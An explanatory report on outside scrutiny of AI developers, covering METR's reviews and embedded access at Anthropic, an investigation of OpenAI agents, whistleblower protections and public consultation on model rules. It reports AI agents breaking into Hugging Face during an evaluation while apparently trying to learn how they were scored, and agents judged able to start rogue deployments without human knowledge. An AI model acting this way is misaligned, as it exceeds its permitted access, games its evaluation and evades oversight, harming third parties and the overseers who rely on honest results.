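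In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because the low rating depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it needs to be reassessed often.

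The review also shows why private documents matter. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

### More access, more redactions

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR changed only minor wording and a point of method in response to Anthropic's comments. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had set different terms for future work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*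 (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their reports.

On 5 November METR published two documents based on much deeper access than it had for its October review. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's policy treats automated research as a growing concern.

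The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say when they depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

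*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was literally consistent with the private estimate, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much it left out.

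Anthropic cut nothing from a review it could have vetoed, but cut a great deal from an assessment based on much more of its data. The difference makes sense because METR had far more confidential information that it could have revealed in November. Anthropic has a fair argument that details of its computing and training would help competitors or malicious users. Readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment, but METR can, so its statement about the importance of the redactions is one of the most useful parts of the document.

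### Four companies in one report

In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one on the industry.

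METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months. An outsider with a customer account couldn't have investigated the question, because it concerned models that weren't on sale and safeguards that customers never see. A review tied to one product launch might also have missed it, because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it.

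The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although scorecards depend on such comparisons for their influence.

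METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It attributed these choices to its need for strong working relationships with the companies. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is probably right about bargaining power, but if companies had been unable to withdraw quietly, METR's report might have included fewer of them, and the public would then have learned less.

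### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation after an incident tests a reviewer's independence more, because the company may face lawsuits and angry customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California later sued OpenAI over the incident. OpenAI invited METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to investigate, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a METR contractor.

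They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. METR couldn't use the credits for salaries, so they gave it less incentive to please OpenAI than a fee would have. But METR still relied on OpenAI for the tools of the investigation as well as the evidence.

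OpenAI set the period under examination, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore report what the agents did and why they seemed to do it, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it or had responded well.

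The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. It invited them back after they raised questions about how it had compiled the data, and again after they noted that the data was incomplete. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but still not every relevant record. They didn't have time to read it all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't question the main model involved.

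OpenAI could redact any private information from METR's report except the scope and terms of the inquiry. The confidential version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report stated otherwise. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, including that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

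Those conclusions aren't flattering to OpenAI, and the company deserves some credit for supplying more data when METR found gaps. But it could have refused, and METR could then only have said so in a report that OpenAI could partly redact. By contrast, when an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate and can demand records. The manufacturer helps establish the facts but takes no part in deciding the probable cause.

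The day before the first visit, METR had made its own proposal for thorough outside investigations of why AI agents act against human intentions. The proposal covered the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share the results. OpenAI gave METR much of that access. But the terms excluded most of the company's decisions before the incident, which a full investigation of root causes would also have had to cover.

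### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Comparable ties might require a financial auditor to step aside.

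The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors home. Money is less of a problem. METR doesn't take payment from companies for these assessments, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which could also help with staffing. But METR still needs the companies' permission for much of its work, which donors can't provide. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. A team that uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal data arguably isn't operationally independent.

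METR's record offers some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. It told the public that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response and hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all four of its reviews of the company's risk reports in 2026. The ratings may have been right, but a lenient reviewer would also have agreed with them, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is correct when the best evidence is confidential. A second evaluator with the same access would help. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

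In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the OpenAI inquiry, Cotra (2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because it was trained to. Even completely independent reviewers would face these problems. If reviewers have to rely on judgement, Cotra wants as much of the evidence as possible to be public so that other researchers can challenge it, but the redactions in November withheld some of it.

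### Who would pay and police professional auditors?

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to replace these one-off agreements with a profession. Its authors, who include several METR employees, want auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models, and to say how much confidence each audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice of early 2026, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The authors recommend it as a minimum for developers of the most advanced models.
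- **AAL-2** involves more private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. It is their near-term goal for the leading companies.
- **AAL-3** would take still less for granted, but the necessary techniques don't exist yet.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

METR's placement at Anthropic seems to be a step towards AAL-2. The scale would be useful to readers because, unlike a word such as "reviewed", it separates what the auditor concluded from how easily the company could have misled the auditor. Under the proposal, each finding would also lapse when its assumptions stop being true, such as after a major model update.

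In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. Arthur Andersen earned about as much from selling other services to the energy company Enron as from auditing its accounts, and approved those accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also proposes standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but doesn't settle on one.

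One proposal for disciplining auditors is an accreditation scheme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. The non-profit would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would also fund published checks on the quality of audits.

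There is good experimental evidence that who appoints and pays auditors affects how accurately they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

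The same design would be possible for AI developers, with a central fund that could be financed by a levy on all of them. But several things changed at once in Gujarat, including the introduction of repeat measurements. An inspector can repeat a measurement by putting a second instrument in the same chimney, whereas a judgement that misalignment risk is "low" is much harder to check while the methods are as unsettled as Cotra says. Random assignment would also need an authority to assign the auditors, since no developer has to accept an auditor it didn't choose unless a law or contract requires it.

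### British testing of American models

Government evaluators can lose access too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse, sometimes before release. As a public body, it doesn't need fees or donations, but many of the models it wants to test belong to American companies. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release.

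The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by the Telegraph, said in October that the administration had withdrawn the request. Neither the two companies nor the president's representatives immediately commented. The reversal lets American developers give the institute early access again without defying their own government, but the report does not mention any requirement that they do so.

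## What can employees tell the public?

Even reviewers based in a company's offices see only what its records contain and what its staff are willing to mention. Employees can point out what is missing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI met a "chilling effect". He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Outside tests of the company's products couldn't have revealed this, because they don't show which papers went unpublished.

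Employees also see whether a company keeps its promises. A safety framework may require a test before release, but outsiders rarely know whether the team had time to run it properly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that several colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working there. Outsiders couldn't easily check Coxon's account, so support from people who could lose their jobs made it more credible.

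### Ways to speak up

| Route | Who hears | Main cost to the employee | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Managers, a compliance team, sometimes the board | Colleagues may guess who complained | A quick repair, which the public may never hear about |
| Government agency | Officials who may be able to investigate | Retaliation, if the concern falls outside the law's protection | An inquiry with access to records |
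| Press | Everyone | Dismissal, or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement | Public pressure, especially if there are documents |
| Open letter | The public, legislators and the employer | Small if many people sign, larger if few do | Proof that a worry is common, but seldom new facts |
| Resignation | Whoever is paying attention that week | A salary, future shares and access to information | A burst of publicity |

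Reporting internally isn't necessarily the safest choice. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites research in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) on corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, in which over 90% of the whistleblowers had reported internally. The figure doesn't prove that internal reports are riskier than external ones, since most people probably complain to their employer first. But the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial misconduct, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only internally.

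Senior researchers can sometimes change a company's decisions without leaving, because they are hard to replace. Curi reports that competition for the best has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI says its positions follow from what it sees in its own technology, and executives also faced a political backlash, so the researchers were not the only influence. Junior testers and contractors have much less bargaining power.

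### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he resigned, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity.

The news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Within about a week, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and wouldn't do so. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take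 them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits media coverage for OpenAI's reversal and notes that the law offered little protection.

OpenAI backed down quickly, probably because the evidence was a contract anyone could read and the clause was easy to remove. Until then, the agreements had also misled outsiders. Someone who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that few had anything to criticise.

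In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment and severance contracts. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarised a Washington Post report, the whistleblowers said the contracts made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower payments and could have penalised them for taking concerns to federal regulators.

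### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

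1. Companies wouldn't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with money people had already earned.
2. They would create a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They wouldn't retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

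The fourth principle is the most demanding, although the signatories accepted that people should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the 13, distinguished trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from the broader category of confidential information, which also includes internal discussions and details of safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. On that view, an employee could reveal that managers had overruled a safety team without giving away how the model works.

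OpenAI partly meets the first two principles. It dropped the exit clause and has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024, but its own compliance team manages the line. It hasn't accepted the fourth principle. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) cited national security and said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* is broader and lists any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including the press, as misconduct.

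### Which companies publish their policies?

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more soon. By late January 2026, Anthropic had released a whistleblowing policy covering breaches of its safety framework. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still hadn't published their policies at that point.

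OpenAI revised the policy in January 2026, expanding it from 3 pages to 13. AIWI, which had sent the company detailed criticism of the old version, judged that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the criticism arrived. AIWI praised new deadlines, including an acknowledgement within two working days and an update within 30. However, OpenAI sets out those deadlines only for reports of misconduct. For AI safety concerns, it promises to tell the employee when the review has ended.

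The safety review is also narrower than an investigation. The compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. If well-informed executives accept a risk that an employee considers reckless, the process may have worked as OpenAI designed it. AIWI found nothing in the policy that lets an employee appeal the outcome.

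Meta's example shows that a good policy isn't enough. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, said it suppressed dissent in other ways, and told it to bring its culture into line with its otherwise reasonable policy. The best-known dispute concerns Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Meta used her severance agreement to obtain an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting the book, but the book became a bestseller anyway. An employee deciding whether to speak may learn more from that order than from the policy. The reviewers also told three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, to adopt and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

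### Dangerous but lawful

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. But an AI company can do something dangerous that no law forbids. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. According to the text on FindLaw, developers of the most advanced models may not retaliate against certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Those employees can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

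The protection is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The provision covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how far that group extends beyond the safety team. Contractors, who often do safety testing, are not covered.

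Suppose an employee in the warfarin case had seen bad test results on drug interactions before the launch. Wrong medical advice isn't one of the listed dangers, and harm to patients in separate conversations doesn't count as a single incident, so California would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law. That law could be SB 53 itself, which bars large developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but a drug interaction wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk.

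Sayidali and colleagues favour a federal bill that would protect AI workers who report any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not it is illegal. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed a similar measure, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It was still pending in August. According to LawAI, New York already protects workers who report serious danger to even one person.

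SB 53 makes it easier for employees to prove why a company fired them, which is often hard. An employee has to show only that a protected report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the threat of a private lawsuit matters more to a large developer.

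### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job.

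*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, says he heard that he had been "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch co-leads AIWI and wrote the article with two other people who support whistleblowers, so the account isn't neutral. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders decide who is right.

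Even if the researchers' account is accurate, SB 53 might not help them. METR isn't a government authority, so telling it about a danger doesn't count as a protected disclosure. OpenAI's policy likewise promises protection for reports to outside authorities, meaning public bodies. The 2024 letter asked for a safe route to an independent expert organisation, and these dismissals suggest why staff might want one. METR relies on interviews with employees, who may now be more guarded.

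### What should stay secret?

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A competitor could exploit details of a training method, and a criminal could exploit a weakness in a safeguard before anyone fixes it. Employees can also misjudge a problem. Someone who sees one failed test may not know that another team has fixed the fault, and a public accusation can harm a colleague who did nothing wrong. The company may be unable to answer the accusation without revealing confidential information.

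None of this justifies a non-disparagement agreement, which can silence even criticism based only on public information. It also doesn't justify hiding a danger from a regulator, who can read confidential documents without publishing them. The risk that an employee is mistaken is a better reason to check a claim before it is made public than to suppress it. The company usually holds the records, so it can disprove a false accusation more easily than an employee can prove a true one.

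Whether to protect employees who go to the press is a harder question. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company creates a danger without breaking the law. Public pressure may then be the only way to change the company's conduct, but SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who goes public. European Union law offers a possible compromise. For breaches of EU law, it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or who reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public. This is close to the fourth principle. Extending the EU rule to serious but lawful dangers would still allow people to be punished for leaking trade secrets without good reason.

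### Pacing the Frontier

Employees can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing their opinions instead of confidential facts. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, workers at several AI companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the full text. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They added that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

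*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, has 1,134 signatures, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. In an early count, 546 signatories were from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous.

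Anthropic supported the statement. OpenAI said that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. These positions were easy for the companies to take because the signatories had addressed their request to Washington, not their employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an earlier, more confrontational letter, in which nearly a thousand people urged Google and OpenAI to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of their AI.

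Mowshowitz thought the cautious wording was necessary to get so many senior people to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" that danger. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to pace themselves.

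## Are users and affected people heard before decisions are made?

Employees can sometimes argue against a decision before their company carries it out. Users usually learn of it when the product changes, and people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it may never learn of it. Some developers ask outsiders for their views beforehand, but the value of this consultation depends on what the company has agreed to do with the answers.

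### Four degrees of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, described public participation as a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle and classed it as tokenism, because people who are consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their opinions. A shorter ladder is enough for AI companies, and the table applies one to the warfarin case, supposing that the developer had approached patients before launching the chatbot.

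| Degree | What the developer does | Who decides about the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Publishes a page saying that the chatbot can be wrong about medicines | The developer |
| Asking for comments | Invites patients' groups to respond to its draft rules for medical answers | The developer |
| Deliberating together | Brings patients, pharmacists and engineers together to work out a recommendation | The developer |
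| Sharing the decision | Agrees not to launch until a patients' panel approves | The developer and the panel |

Deliberation differs from asking for comments because participants hear each other's reasons and can change their minds. A pharmacist might persuade the engineers that the chatbot should always ask which other drugs a person takes. If she fails, the developer can still launch, just as it could if it had only published information or collected comments, although it risks some embarrassment for ignoring advice it asked for. Other people can stop the launch only if the company shares the decision with them.

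Companies rarely share decisions about AI with the people affected, and they tend to do so when those people have bargaining power. Hollywood's writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, and the studios, which needed scripts, then agreed not to make them use AI. Chatbot users have no comparable bargaining power over developers, and the writers' agreement binds companies that use AI, not the ones that build it.

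### What developers do in practice

Official advice on responsible AI usually recommends giving outsiders more power over decisions. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including United Nations bodies and Amnesty International. They left out guidance from private companies because they wanted to compare the advice with what companies do. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders partly to rebalance decision-making power.

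The researchers then surveyed 130 people who build AI systems. They asked mostly about one system each person had worked on, to learn what people had done rather than what they approved of. Ten respondents also gave interviews of about an hour.

Only 4% of the 130 developers, about five people, had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. At least about six in seven of those whose systems affected the public therefore hadn't involved it. Only 11% had involved people affected by a system they don't use, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with it, although 32% said their system affected such people. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it. That result is weak for the general public, because five people are too few for a statistical test to detect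 much.

Outsiders also came in late. The most common methods of involving them were prototype trials (42%) and usability tests (41%), which both require a product that already exists in some form. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement happened at later stages. None of the ten described deciding a system's purpose with its future users or the people it would affect. Management, or a customer's management, had nearly always chosen it already.

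People gave mostly commercial reasons. More than half wanted to understand what stakeholders needed, while 11% wanted to give affected people some say. One interviewee had warned managers of significant risks to a vulnerable group, and got the impression that the managers would "do a bit" once bad press threatened the company's numbers. The interviewee also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

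These figures are rough. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific couldn't filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions. Few respondents are likely to have worked on models like ChatGPT. The interviewees volunteered and seemed keener on involving outsiders than most of their colleagues, so ordinary practice may be worse than they described.

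Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, compared the websites of four of the big chatbot developers (OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) with their technical documents. They also asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company the same five questions, on subjects such as self-harm, abuse and the use of personal data. The newer chatbots mostly described specific procedures, while the older ones had given general answers. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that developers do respond to users' concerns.

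That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The paper acknowledges that a chatbot can be wrong about its own rules. For instance, OpenAI's and xAI's chatbots denied that the companies trained on personal data, but journalists had reported that both did. A newer model may also behave better for reasons unrelated to complaints. The paper opens with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI refined its models after his family and others sued, and created an eight-member expert council on well-being after an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. Because these changes followed legal and regulatory pressure, they cannot be credited to user complaints alone.

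The paper's firmer finding is that none of the four companies named anyone who was responsible for its models or had the power to deal with users' concerns. Aaronson and Moreno want governments to require companies to have a complaints portal and a designated person who makes sure the company responds to documented complaints.

### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

OpenAI has asked for comments on its Model Spec, the rules for its models' behaviour, since it published the first draft in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) said people should be able to understand and discuss the choices involved. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said the company used feedback on that draft in the next major version and began pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

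OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more elaborate exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right answer is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the company looked for disagreements between the people and the model. A researcher, and separately an AI model, turned those disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

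People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, which is less reassuring than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the answers in pairs, random rankings would agree with people half the time. The participants didn't review the Spec itself, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers regardless of what the Spec said.

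OpenAI adopted some of the proposals and set others aside. According to LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, the accepted changes included political content for broad audiences, while those set aside included political content tailored to particular groups and erotica for adults. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following public opinion, since someone judging a single conversation can't see whether a permissive rule would let a political campaign manipulate people on a large scale.

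But OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override. The company didn't take its final proposals back to the participants either, so it doesn't know whether they would have recognised their own views. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults after all, and OpenAI later postponed the change. The survey participants had no say in either decision.

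OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback with many changes since the first version. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can't tell how many of the changes OpenAI would have made without public feedback. The Model Spec still helps them tell intended behaviour from faults, as Steven Adler did with GPT-4o's flattery.

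In 2023, Anthropic had given the public a larger role, though only in an experiment. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Researchers merged and reworded the popular ones, then trained a small model on them and another on Anthropic's own principles. The two lists shared about half of their ideas. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. It wasn't the model Anthropic was selling, but in 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to its rules for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced those rules with a much longer document written by its own staff.

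The newest example is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own models. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reported that Microsoft published the 37-page draft on 14 September and wants it to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability and above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

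Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, so objections could still affect the first models it trains on the code, whereas OpenAI's survey covered rules it was already applying. To judge Microsoft's consultation, outsiders would need to see the comments it received and an account of what it changed in response. With only the finished code, they couldn't tell a change the public asked for from one Microsoft had already planned.

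### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has gone further than these companies in one narrow area. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, has ruled on whether particular posts should stay on the company's social networks. A user who has lost an appeal to Meta can ask the Board to take the case, although it accepts very few. Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law. The Just Security article, written by a founding member, describes one case in which Meta had removed an anti-scam video by the Taiwanese authorities. Meta reversed its decision when the Board overruled it.

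The Board can only advise Meta on general policies, new products and the system that chooses what people see, and Meta may decline its recommendations. It therefore had no vote on whether to launch Muse Image. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board criticised how Meta had made these changes, but had no power to reverse them.

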